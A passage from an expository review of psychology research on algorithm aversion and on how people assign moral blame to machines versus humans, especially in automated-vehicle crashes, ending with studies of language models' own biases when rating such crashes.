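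People's own stake in the decision also matters. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI advice, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice, though less so when the matter had little personal relevance. Someone reading about another person being refused a benefit is a bystander, as are the participants in most experiments on blame, so their answers may understate how reluctant people would be to let a machine decide their own case.

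Aversion also appears to be shrinking. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people over two decades and found a slight average aversion (d = −0.21), which was close to zero in the most recent years. The aversion was also weaker in more realistic studies, so part of it may come from artificial experiments. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) used 287 effect sizes covering more than 119,000 people and also found a small, decreasing reluctance. These meta-analyses probably share many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the totals suggest. They also measure reactions to AI in general, and people could get used to AI without becoming more forgiving of its mistakes.

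The meta-analyses conflict on robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for disembodied algorithms, but Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative reactions. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting how people will react to a robot.

An experiment from March 2025 fits the downward trend. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked 349 people in the UK to judge whether answers to five economics questions were correct, and paid them £0.50 for each accurate judgement. All participants saw the same answers, but some read that they came from economists, others read that they came from AI chatbots, and a control group received no information about the source. Participants did not significantly favour the economists, either on questions with a clear mathematical answer or on questions that called for judgement.

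The experiment compared groups of fewer than 70 people each, so it could have missed a small preference. Participants received no feedback until the end, so they weren't shown a chatbot's mistakes as they went along. Like Logg and colleagues' results, the experiment's result concerns people's starting opinion of a machine.

### Why people give up on the machine

Antoniou separates two possible sources of aversion. People may believe that algorithms are less able, or they may simply dislike relying on them. In simplified form, the model is:

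aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, shrinks as people get clearer evidence about the quality of the work itself. With perfect evidence, w is zero and any remaining aversion comes from dislike. If aversion disappears once people can check an answer for themselves, it came from beliefs.

In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own were about equally confident in the model (2.63 on a five-point scale) and in themselves (2.66), yet most bet on themselves. This suggests that something besides confidence influenced their choice, although the scale may be too crude to capture what they thought of the model.

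César Hidalgo argues that people expect machines to be perfect, which is one possible explanation for why they lose confidence in a machine that errs. In the larger airline experiment, control participants expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and expected to get about 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2, so they were far too optimistic about both. Participants who had seen only the model's results expected it to get 15 right, and those who had seen only their own results expected to get 8 right. Both figures were about half the control group's, but expectations of the model fell by more states because they started higher.

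The psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed that people accept that an algorithm must sometimes err but believe that a human could get everything right. Dietvorst and colleagues found no support for this. Every group of participants thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction.

People may also think that a machine can't learn from its mistakes. Across four experiments, participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. This was reasonable, since the model was a fixed formula. But the ability to learn helped little in the admissions task, because participants received no feedback during the ten paid forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues collected these ratings as exploratory data and did not test whether they affected anyone's choice.

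An AI system that learns from data might avoid this objection. But in Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's Twitter story, customers judged the company more harshly when the algorithm at fault was one that learned.

The evidence is stronger that people want a decision-maker to recognise what is particular about their case. Qin and colleagues found that when AI seemed more capable, the average response was mild appreciation (0.27) if personal treatment seemed unnecessary, but clear aversion (−0.43) if it seemed necessary. This fits the ratings in Dietvorst and colleagues' work, where participants thought humans were better at treating each student individually but saw no such advantage when the task was ranking states. An institution can fail people in the same way, since a welfare office that applies one rule to everybody may seem no more attentive than a program. These studies compared AI with human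 decision-makers in general, so they can't show whether people would prefer that office to the program.

The desire for control is easier to isolate, because the follow-up experiments varied it directly. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists it among the causes of aversion and gives everyday examples, such as finding one's own way instead of using a navigation app. But in a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were also more willing to use another person's forecasts if they could modify them, so some of what looks like algorithm aversion is a reluctance to hand a decision over to anyone.

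### Reducing aversion

Sunstein and Gaffe point out that avoiding an algorithm is no mistake when people do the job better. Where the algorithm is better, interventions against aversion help a little. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments and found an average improvement of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of two methods: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and presenting the task as more objective. The second fits Qin and colleagues' framework, because an objective task seems to need less personal treatment.

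Information alone will not persuade everyone. In surveys across a range of settings, *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between preferring a human decision-maker and preferring an algorithm. It also reports that many people moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, while many others did not change their minds.

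## Judging people by intention and machines by outcome

People who give up on a forecasting model are judging its competence. When people judge whether an action was morally wrong, they aren't always harsher on machines. They tend to judge an accident as more wrong when a machine causes it, but harm that looks deliberate as more wrong when a person causes it.

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) provide the main evidence in *How Humans Judge Machines*. They wrote more than 80 scenarios, each with a human and a machine version, and randomly assigned 5,904 people in the US to read about either humans or machines. Each participant read seven or eight scenarios, and between 150 and 200 people judged each version. For most scenarios, participants rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was.

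### The tsunami and other scenarios

In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. The decision-maker, a politician or an algorithm, can either save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. Separate groups read that the decision-maker chose the safe option, took the risk and succeeded, or took the risk and failed.

Participants judged the politician and the algorithm about equally for choosing the safe option. When the evacuation failed, they judged the politician much more favourably than the algorithm, even though they thought the two had acted equally intentionally. Results were similar in scenarios about a forest fire and a hurricane.

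Participants also gave the politician more credit than the algorithm when the evacuation succeeded, which was the best possible outcome. This doesn't fit a simple rule that people judge machines by outcomes. Participants saw the politician's successful decision as more intentional, so they may have credited the attempt as well as the result.

In other scenarios, participants were more lenient towards the machine:

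| What happened | How participants judged the machine, compared with a person |
|---|---|
| An evacuation failed and many people died | Much more harshly |
| A vehicle swerved to avoid a falling tree and injured a pedestrian | More harshly |
| A songwriter plagiarised lesser-known artists | Slightly more leniently |
| A cleaner wiped a bathroom floor with an old national flag | More leniently |
| A decision-maker discriminated in hiring, admissions or promotions | More leniently |
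| A decision-maker corrected such discrimination | With less credit |

Hidalgo and colleagues also asked about job losses, their closest comparison between a machine and an ordinary business practice. In most cases, participants reacted less negatively when workers lost their jobs to technology than when they lost them to outsourcing, offshoring, immigrants or younger workers. Here, people tolerated the same harm more when a machine was involved.

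### Predicting wrongness from harm and intention

To look for a pattern across the scenarios, Hidalgo and colleagues fitted the same equation to judgements of humans and of machines, using more than 27,000 responses:

wrongness = a + b × harm + c × intention + d × harm × intention

All ratings run from 0 to 1. The number b measures how much worse an unintentional action seems as its harm increases, and d measures how much more harm counts when the action seems intentional.

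When an action seemed completely unintentional, harm counted almost twice as much against a machine (b = 0.345) as against a human (b = 0.182). When it seemed fully intentional, harm counted slightly more against a human (b + d = 0.182 + 0.513 = 0.695) than against a machine (b + d = 0.345 + 0.303 = 0.648).

Zhang and colleagues later repeated the exercise with 625 people in the UK and published complete equations:

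- Person: wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention
- Machine: wrongness = 0.199 + 0.334 × harm + 0.216 × intention + 0.158 × harm × intention

Their nine stories included the one about the falling tree. Suppose an observer thinks that the pedestrian's injury was serious (harm = 0.8) and that the swerve was almost entirely accidental (intention = 0.1). The equations give:

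- Person: 0.161 + 0.163 + 0.037 + 0.018 = 0.38
- Machine: 0.199 + 0.267 + 0.022 + 0.013 = 0.50

The difference of 0.12 is about half a step on a five-point scale, and most of it comes from the greater weight on harm. If the observer instead thinks the vehicle hit the pedestrian on purpose (intention = 0.9), the person's score rises to 0.82 and the machine's to 0.77, so the person's action seems worse. With harm at 0.8, the scores are equal when intention is about 0.67.

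Hidalgo and colleagues sum this up as people judging humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. The equations support the weaker claim that intention counts for both, but more for humans. In the example, the change in intention adds 0.44 to the person's score and 0.27 to the machine's, so Hidalgo goes too far when he writes in Scientific American that intent is irrelevant to how people judge machines. Outcomes also matter a great deal when people judge humans. In the book's data, harm alone accounted for more than 40% of the variation in wrongness for humans as well as for machines.

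The equations also can't show what causes what. The same participants rated harm, intention and wrongness, and all three ratings depended on whether the agent was a person or a machine. Someone who already disapproves of a machine may rate its accident as more harmful for that reason. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their approach a "heroic assumption".

### Why people excuse human accidents

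Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see a human's accident as bad luck and a machine's as a malfunction. When the driver in the story was human, participants were more likely to say they would have done the same thing. They also tended to rate the driverless car's accident as slightly more intentional than the human driver's, although neither had any control over the falling tree.

Participants tended to see either a lot of intention or very little in a human's action, whereas their ratings for machines clustered in between. People therefore seldom excuse a machine as fully as an unlucky human, or condemn it as fully as a malicious one. This also counts against the idea that people simply favour humans, since a general bias against machines would make them judge machines more harshly whether the harm was accidental or deliberate.

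In Malle's path model, blame for an unintended harm depends on whether the agent could have prevented it, which suggests another reason for the difference. Most people know roughly what a driver can do in the second before a tree lands, but they may suppose that a better-designed car would have avoided it. Other driving experiments have found that people blame human drivers more than automated cars, so people may excuse the driver only when the driver made no mistake.

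Hidalgo and colleagues also speculate that people judge a government by the intentions they attribute to its leaders, even though a bureaucracy resembles a machine in that its staff follow rules and few of them can decide anything for themselves. The same policy can therefore look honest to a supporter and suspicious to an opponent. The researchers think this is less true of companies, because few car buyers care who runs the manufacturer.

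If Hidalgo and colleagues are right that people judge humans by intention and machines by outcome, people could forgive a government for a harmful scheme because its leaders seemed to mean well, but could not forgive a program for that reason. This would help explain why people might tolerate harm from an institution and reject the same harm from a machine. But the explanation would apply only to people who trusted the leaders, and Hidalgo and colleagues offer no experiment to support it.

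### Unfairness and discrimination

When the harm is discrimination, people are often more lenient towards machines than towards humans. Hidalgo and colleagues found that participants saw a biased decision as more intentional and more wrong when a human made it. The researchers attribute the difference in perceived wrongness mostly to the difference in perceived intention.

Yochanan Bigman and colleagues studied hiring discrimination against women in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2023). Across eight studies, participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, largely because they saw the algorithm as less motivated by prejudice. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible. A woman denied a job by an algorithm is harmed as much as one rejected by a prejudiced person, but the company may face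 less pressure to put things right.

This leniency has limits, since Srinivasan and Abi found the opposite for a university that misjudged applicants' personalities.

Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, tested a wider range of misconduct. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral violations into six types: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression. Their 18 scenarios included a trainer jabbing a dog to make it do tricks, a referee making bad calls to help a favoured team, and a mascot booing its own school's team. Each scenario had a human and a machine version. In the second and more closely matched of their two studies, 281 people each read six scenarios, one of each type.

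| Average rating | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the action (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Blame for the agent (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 2.34 |
| Agent's ability to change the outcome (1 to 4) | 3.60 | 2.01 |
| Share who thought the action was intentional | 82% | 44% |

Participants thought the machines had done almost as much wrong as the humans, but were much less willing to blame the machines. The gap in blame was about ten times the gap in wrongness.

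Most of the gap in blame disappeared when Maninger and Shank adjusted for wrongness, ability, intention and the other elements of Malle's path model. For unfairness, the gap reversed, and participants blamed a machine more than a human they had rated the same in these respects. They seem to have excused unfair machines because they thought the machines couldn't avoid being unfair, which suggests that people may excuse machines less as the machines become more capable.

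Hidalgo and colleagues found that people judge machines more harshly than humans for physical harm, whereas Maninger and Shank found that harmful acts seemed more wrong when humans committed them. The difference probably comes from the stories each study used. Hidalgo's stories about physical harm mostly involved accidents, but Maninger and Shank's stories about harm involved jabbing a dog and insulting a woman's appearance, which people usually do on purpose. Both results fit equations in which intention counts more against a human than against a machine.

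### Changing how much mind people see

If people excuse or condemn a machine based on how much mind they see in it, describing the same machine differently should change their judgement. Zhang and colleagues tested this by describing a machine as high or low in agency and in experience (the capacity to feel).

Participants judged the high-agency machine more like a person. In the falling-tree example, with the same harm and intention ratings as before, the equations give a wrongness score of 0.52 for a low-agency machine, 0.42 for a high-agency machine and 0.38 for a person. Across all combinations of harm and intention, the average gap between machine and person was 0.068 for the low-agency machine and 0.030 for the high-agency one. Giving the machine feelings had no consistent effect. To get these equations, Zhang and colleagues dropped every term that wasn't statistically significant under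 two methods of analysis, so the real pattern is probably more complicated.

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) compared blame for robots and ordinary machines, using 24 accident stories that changed little more than the label. In one, a metal rod impaled the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others that "a fabrication machine" was. Across the stories, the 145 participants saw more agency in the robots and blamed them more, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. A second study with 143 people found a blame gap of 0.35 points. Participants thought both robots and machines had almost no capacity to feel, so perceived feelings can't explain the difference.

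In a third study, 282 people read about a military robot that fired its machine gun during a raid, after which a civilian girl died. Blame for the robot averaged 3.53 among participants told it was highly sophisticated and 2.95 among those told it was less sophisticated. Blame for the commanding officer averaged about 5 in both groups. The descriptions also differed in how closely a human supervised the robot, which could itself have affected blame.

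Agency made a machine's accidents seem less wrong in Zhang and colleagues' experiment but made the machine seem more blameworthy in Dawtry and Callan's. The most likely explanation is that agency affects judgements of wrongness and blame differently. People may not see a simple machine as something they can blame, but they also can't excuse it by saying it meant well. Neither team measured both judgements, so this explanation still needs testing.

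In a *PLOS ONE* study, Minjoo Joo of Sookmyung Women's University in Seoul had participants read about real cases involving AI, such as software that added racist tags to photographs. Some versions gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants blamed an AI considerably more when they saw its mind as more human-like, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024).

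Joo warns that companies could use such systems as scapegoats. When participants had to divide the blame among the parties, the company's share fell, but a larger share for one party always leaves less for the others. When participants rated each party separately, they blamed the company as much as before, so a scapegoat deflects less blame than the drop in the company's share suggests.

### Moral dilemmas

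Nobody chose to hurt anyone in the accidents. Malle and colleagues studied deliberate choices, using the runaway mine train dilemma that Chen and Xie later borrowed. Hidalgo and colleagues argue that people prefer machines to sacrifice one person to save four because they judge machines by outcome, and one death is a better outcome than four.

That preference now looks weak. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction. Chen and Xie report that Malle's team has since run thirteen studies and found that people expect much the same of humans and robots in such dilemmas. But people still blame humans less than robots for doing nothing, perhaps because they sympathise with someone who can't bring himself to kill.

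In other dilemmas, people do expect different things of machines and humans. Chen and Xie cite research in which people were more willing to let a robot than a human use one victim as a means of saving others. They also cite a study on sharing scarce resources in which people more often wanted an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit, so people don't simply want machines to maximise good outcomes.

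Results also vary between experiments by the same team. *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three experiments that Yuyan Zhang's team ran with Chinese undergraduates. In the first, 195 students judged a human's decision about a runaway trolley to be more moral than an AI's, whichever decision it was, and blamed the AI more. In the second, the agent could stop the trolley only by pushing someone off a footbridge, and students judged the human and the AI no differently. In the third, which covered both dilemmas, 236 students again blamed the AI more for diverting the trolley but did not judge its decision to be less moral.

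In their own experiment, Chen and Xie compared the repairman with the robot and also asked another group about the company's engineers. They asked all participants what should be done as well as what was permissible.

| Whose decision participants judged | Sacrifice is permissible | Sacrifice should be made |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
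| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The clearest difference is between the robot and the engineers. Participants were 13.4 percentage points less likely to say that engineers should program the robot to make the sacrifice than to say that the robot should make it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand times. The evidence that people are stricter with engineers than with a repairman is weaker, because that gap, 7.8 points, falls just short of statistical significance.

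Chen and Xie suggest that people may object to turning a tragic exception into a policy, since a repairman makes one desperate decision while an engineer has time to think and writes a rule for every similar case. They also suggest that people may object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all. In written comments, 12.4% of participants who read about the robot and its programmers objected mainly that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% of those who read about the robot alone. A language model sorted the comments, and Chen and Xie treat this analysis as tentative.

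Many other experiments describe a robot or an algorithm as if nobody had made it, whereas news reports about a harmful AI system usually name the company behind it. Given the effect of mentioning programmers, these experiments may make the public look more lenient towards machines than it would be in a real case.

### When a human and a machine both act

Whether an agent violated a norm may affect blame more than whether the agent was a human or a machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants in total, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to the harm. In the first two studies, participants blamed an agent more if it had violated a norm, and the increase was about the same for machines and humans.

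This seems to conflict with the large gap in blame that Maninger and Shank found, but the two studies described different kinds of machines. Maninger and Shank's machines included a weight-loss kiosk and a smart home system, and participants thought the machines had little power to change what happened. Meier and colleagues described machines that acted autonomously in jobs with recognised standards. People may treat a machine much as they treat a human if they see it as responsible for doing a job properly. Meier and colleagues' participants may also have tried harder to be consistent because the human and the machine appeared in the same story.

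In the third study, the more participants blamed the human, the less they blamed the machine, and vice versa. A surgeon accused of harming a patient might therefore benefit from showing that the surgical robot broke a rule, just as she might from showing that a colleague did.

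## Blame for crashes by human and machine drivers

In some experiments, people blame an automated car more than a human driver for the same crash, and in others they blame it less. Most of the results are consistent once we account for who was in control, who made a mistake, and what each driver should have been able to do. People tend to blame the machine more when it drives alone and danger appears suddenly. They tend to blame the human more when both drivers could have prevented the crash, or when a person would have seen the danger coming.

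### The same crash with a different driver

Peng Liu and Du studied crashes of semi-automated cars, which can drive themselves while a person supervises and stays ready to take over. Participants read about a crash caused by either the person or the automated system. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that participants judged the crash more severe and less acceptable when the system had caused it, whether the victim was injured or killed. They also assigned more blame and thought the victim should receive more compensation. Since the physical harm was the same, the severity ratings must reflect something else.

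Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, give the ratings from one of these experiments, in which 325 people in China read a news report about a fatal crash:

| Average rating (1 to 10) | Human caused the crash | Automated system caused it | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 7.42 | 7.92 | 0.27 |
| Responsibility for causing the death | 7.22 | 7.90 | 0.36 |
| Negative feeling about the crash | 7.04 | 7.81 | 0.42 |

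These effects are small. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant from the machine group would assign more blame than one from the human group about 58% of the time.

The wording may also have widened the gap. Participants in the human group rated only the driver, whereas those in the machine group rated the automated system and its manufacturer together. Someone who blamed only the manufacturer would have given the same answer as someone who blamed the system. The causes of the crashes also differed, since the human had been inattentive and the system had malfunctioned.

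Liu and Du argue that people blame machines more partly because a machine's crash upsets them more. The larger gap in feeling is consistent with this, but the same participants rated both feeling and blame, so blaming the machine could also have made them feel worse.

A later experiment, which Liu helped to run, counts against the idea that feelings generally explain the extra blame. Chu and colleagues told 259 people in China about a supermarket's vehicle that swerved to avoid a car changing lanes, lost control and killed a pedestrian. Participants gave the automated vehicle and its manufacturer an average blame rating of 6.73, compared with 5.24 for a human driver. That gap is about three times as large as the one in the earlier experiment, yet participants felt no worse about the machine's crash (7.38) than about the human's (7.43).

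After 300 people rode in a semi-automated car in a field experiment by Liu's team, they trusted such cars more and felt less negative about them. Legal experience seems to do less to prevent bias, since *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, by Rachlinski and Wistrich, found a bias against self-driving vehicles among 967 trial judges.

### When both drivers make a mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, seem to have found the opposite. They had in mind two real fatal crashes, after which the press focused on the human. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that neither the system nor the driver had noticed, and in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after both the car and its backup driver failed to brake in time.

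In the experiments, each shared car had a main driver and a backup driver who could override the main one. Toyota's Guardian has a human main driver and a machine backup, while Tesla's Autopilot has the reverse. Participants read about two ways in which such a car could kill a pedestrian:

- **Bad intervention:** The main driver correctly stays on course, but the backup driver swerves into the pedestrian. Only the backup driver makes a mistake.
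- **Missed intervention:** The main driver stays on a course that will hit the pedestrian, and the backup driver does nothing. Both make a mistake.

Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together. For the machine driver, participants rated either the car or the company that designed it.

The first study had 786 participants. After a bad intervention, the driver who had made the mistake scored about 64 points higher than the one who hadn't, and whether that driver was human or machine made no reliable difference. This fits Meier and colleagues' finding that people blame whoever broke the norm. But after a missed intervention, humans scored about 17 points higher than machines.

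That gap arose because participants blamed a machine less when a human was also at fault. When both the main driver and the backup were machines, each scored 68. When the backup was human, the machine main driver scored 57, although it had done the same thing. In the second study, a machine scored 76 when it drove alone, 60 when it had a human backup, and 49 when it was the backup to a human.

The effect shrank in more realistic tests. When participants read the stories as newspaper articles, the human scored about 11 points higher. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people in the US, the gap was only 2.6 points, though chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. The 17-point gap probably exaggerates how differently the general public would judge the two.

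Awad and colleagues' result is compatible with Liu and Du's because the crashes differed. Liu and Du's participants judged crashes with one culprit, either a human or a machine. In Awad and colleagues' missed-intervention crashes, both were at fault, so participants could excuse one by blaming the other.

The bad intervention matches Liu and Du's crash more closely, since only one driver is at fault, but the findings still differ. Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference in blame between human and machine, while Liu and Du found slightly more blame for the machine. Their half-point gap could be due to the inclusion of the manufacturer in their question, the contrast between inattention and malfunction, or differences between Chinese and US participants.

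Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient towards the makers of shared-control cars. They point out that before the 1960s, carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people inside their cars because negligent drivers were blamed. It took new laws to make carmakers design cars that protect occupants in a crash. In both cases, the carmaker benefits when the blame falls on a human driver.

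Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that observers hold a person more responsible for an AI's mistake simply because the person had the option of taking control, even if there was no time to use it.

### Difficult and unfamiliar situations

If people blame drivers for what they could have avoided, they should blame them less when driving is difficult. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, tested this with stories in which a human or a machine, driving alone, makes a mistake and crashes. In one simple situation, the driver enters an empty roundabout and hits its centre. Complex situations add something that makes the mistake harder to avoid. Novel situations are ones drivers rarely face, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

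In Franklin and colleagues' second study, with 317 people, participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers in both novel and complex situations. The comparison for simple situations was inconclusive. Average blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones, and participants made allowances for both types of driver. The results did not fit the expectation that people would excuse machines in novel situations, where a person's common sense helps, and humans in complex ones, where fast calculation helps.

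The evidence is weaker than the overall result suggests, because when Franklin and colleagues analysed the five stories separately, only two showed a statistically significant gap in blame. But in their first study, 198 people in the UK also blamed machines more across a different mix of simple and complex situations.

Participants in the second study rated the same situations as harder for a machine than for a human, and thought a machine slightly more likely to make a mistake. These answers don't fit well with the idea that people blame machines more because they believe machines drive better. The question about mistakes came after five stories that all ended in a crash, which may have distorted the answers. But Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may instead think a machine should meet a higher standard before anyone lets it drive, even if they doubt that it does.

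### The stopped bus

*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) describes a crash for which people blamed a human driver more than an autonomous system. The researchers asked 206 people in the UK to imagine being a passenger in six road incidents. Half read that an experienced driver was in control, and half that an advanced autonomous system was. Both drivers had an "impeccable safety record".

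Participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human driver in five of the six scenarios, including one in which a child ran out between parked cars. They blamed the human driver more in the sixth, in which someone crossed in front of a stopped bus as the car was passing it.

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues suspected that the difference arose from whether the driver had any warning. An attentive driver who sees a stopped bus can infer that passengers may be about to cross, even before any come into view. People may expect a human to make that inference, but expect a machine to react better than a human when a child appears without warning.

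To test this, they wrote two versions of each of four scenarios and showed them to 200 new participants. In one scenario, a pedestrian either faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out, or faces away from the road and steps backwards into it. In another, two people on the pavement are either quarrelling fiercely or chatting pleasantly before one of them steps out.

Participants tended to blame the human more when there were clear warning signs and the machine more when there weren't. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues had predicted this reversal, which makes it more convincing than if they had only explained it afterwards. But the effect was weak, accounting for about 2% of the variation in blame, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about three times in a hundred.

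The outcome also affected blame. In the first experiment, participants blamed the autonomous system more after a collision but not after a near miss, even though the same events led up to both. This resembles Hidalgo and colleagues' finding that people count harm more heavily against a machine than against a human when an action seems accidental.

Participants didn't trust the autonomous system more than the human driver afterwards, even in the bus scenario, where they blamed it less. Their trust in the system correlated strongly with their earlier attitudes to autonomous vehicles (0.50 to 0.62), but their blame was almost unrelated to those attitudes. Trust in the human driver was much less closely related to earlier attitudes to human drivers. Participants seem to have judged the human as an individual and the autonomous system as a typical example of its kind.

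### When people learn what happened

If assumptions about drivers cause the difference in blame, giving people the facts should reduce it. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, gave 2,647 people a deliberately vague account of a collision at a busy junction involving either a human taxi driver or a self-driving car. At this point, average blame was 64.0 out of 100 for the car and 59.8 for the human (d = 0.16).

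The researchers then told participants whether the driver wanted the crash, caused it intentionally, could foresee it, could prevent it and tried to prevent it, varying the answers at random. Once participants had all five answers, they no longer blamed the car and the human to reliably different degrees. With a sample this large, the researchers would probably have detected even a small difference.

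Participants blamed a driver less if the driver had tried to prevent the crash or couldn't have foreseen it. Causing the crash intentionally increased blame more for the human (about 12 points) than for the car (about 6).

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, drivers who lacked the capability to prevent the crash received 4.6 points more blame than those who had it. Participants may have thought that a driver who couldn't prevent a crash should not have been on the road. This explanation would fit Franklin and colleagues' suggestion about standards, but the experiment didn't test it.

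### Which explanation fits

The table sets the experiments side by side. The fourth column combines what participants read or reported with what the researchers think participants assumed.

| Experiment | Who had control | Who made a mistake | What people could expect of each driver | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Du | Human and machine shared it | One of them | The human should pay attention, and the machine should work properly | Machine and its maker, slightly |
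| Awad and colleagues, bad intervention | Two drivers shared it | Backup driver | Either should leave a safe course alone | No reliable difference |
| Awad and colleagues, missed intervention | Two drivers shared it | Both | Either should avoid the pedestrian | Human |
| Franklin and colleagues | One driver alone | That driver | Participants thought the machine slightly likelier to err | Machine, except perhaps in simple situations |
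| Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, little warning | One driver alone | Unclear, as others contributed | The machine should react faster | Machine |
| Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, clear warning | One driver alone | Unclear, as others contributed | The human should see it coming | Human |
| Chu and colleagues, supermarket vehicle | One driver alone | Another vehicle set off the crash | Not measured | Machine and its maker |
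| Stojilović and colleagues, vague account | One driver alone | Unclear | Participants had to guess | Machine, slightly |
| Stojilović and colleagues, full information | One driver alone | Varied | The researchers told them | No reliable difference |

A general prejudice against machines would explain the rows in which the machine received more blame, but not the results when both drivers make a mistake or when there is a clear warning. Negative feelings may contribute to blame in Liu and Du's experiment, but they can't explain the result for the supermarket crash, where participants felt equally bad about both drivers.

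Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues offer a better explanation. They argue that people blame a driver for failing to do what they think that type of driver can do. In the path model of blame, this corresponds to asking whether the agent could have prevented the harm. Their account explains why a warning shifts blame to the human, and why the gap closes when people no longer have to guess what the driver could foresee or prevent.

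The account needs two additions to cover every row. One is that people judge a driver by what it ought to be capable of, as well as by what they expect it to do. If only expectations mattered, Franklin and colleagues' participants should have blamed the machine less, since they thought it more likely to make a mistake. But someone can predict that a driverless car will fail and still think its maker had a duty to build a better one.

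The other addition is that people blame the human first when a human and a machine both fall short. Otherwise it is hard to see why a machine backup should get less blame than the human it was supposed to correct. Awad and colleagues point to research showing that people find a voluntary act a better explanation of an event than a physical cause, but they leave open whether an automated car's behaviour seems more like a voluntary act or a physical cause. Malle and colleagues say that a proper target of blame must understand norms, which would also favour blaming the human.

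With these additions, the account is consistent with the main result in every row, but it has had only one direct test. In that test, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues predicted the effect of warning signs in advance and found it to be weak. The additions were based on results already known. A better test would vary both what participants learn about the machine's ability and whether a human shares control, within the same story. If the account is right, praising the machine's ability would increase the blame it receives when it drives alone, and adding a negligent human would reduce that blame.

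Participants in these experiments often associate the machine with a company, either because the question mentions one or because they think of one themselves. Some of the extra blame for automated cars may therefore be blame for their manufacturers, which would mean that people were being strict with an institution.

### Language models as judges of crashes

Language models learn from human writing, so they could pick up the same bias. In 2023, Chu and colleagues gave several crash stories to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For Liu and Du's crash story, GPT-4 gave the automated system and its manufacturer an average blame rating of 9.01, compared with 8.30 for the human driver. GPT-3.5's ratings did not differ reliably.

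The supermarket crash was a harder test because Chu and colleagues had only just written it, so it was unlikely to be in the models' training data. Both models blamed the machine more than the human, GPT-4 by 2.9 points and GPT-3.5 by 1.0, compared with 1.5 for human participants. But in Hidalgo and colleagues' stories about unlucky accidents, GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as less intentional than the human driver's, whereas people had seen it as more intentional.

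Both models are now several generations old, and the closest test of newer ones measured trust. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which eight models rated how much they would trust a human expert or an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. Every model rated human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. When Bo and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the average gap was close to zero.

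The bias in crash judgements may have faded in the same way, but a model can rate an algorithm as trustworthy and still assign it more blame after a crash. Researchers who substitute language models for survey participants can't yet assume that the models' ratings of machines will match the public's judgements.

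## The error rates people will accept from machines

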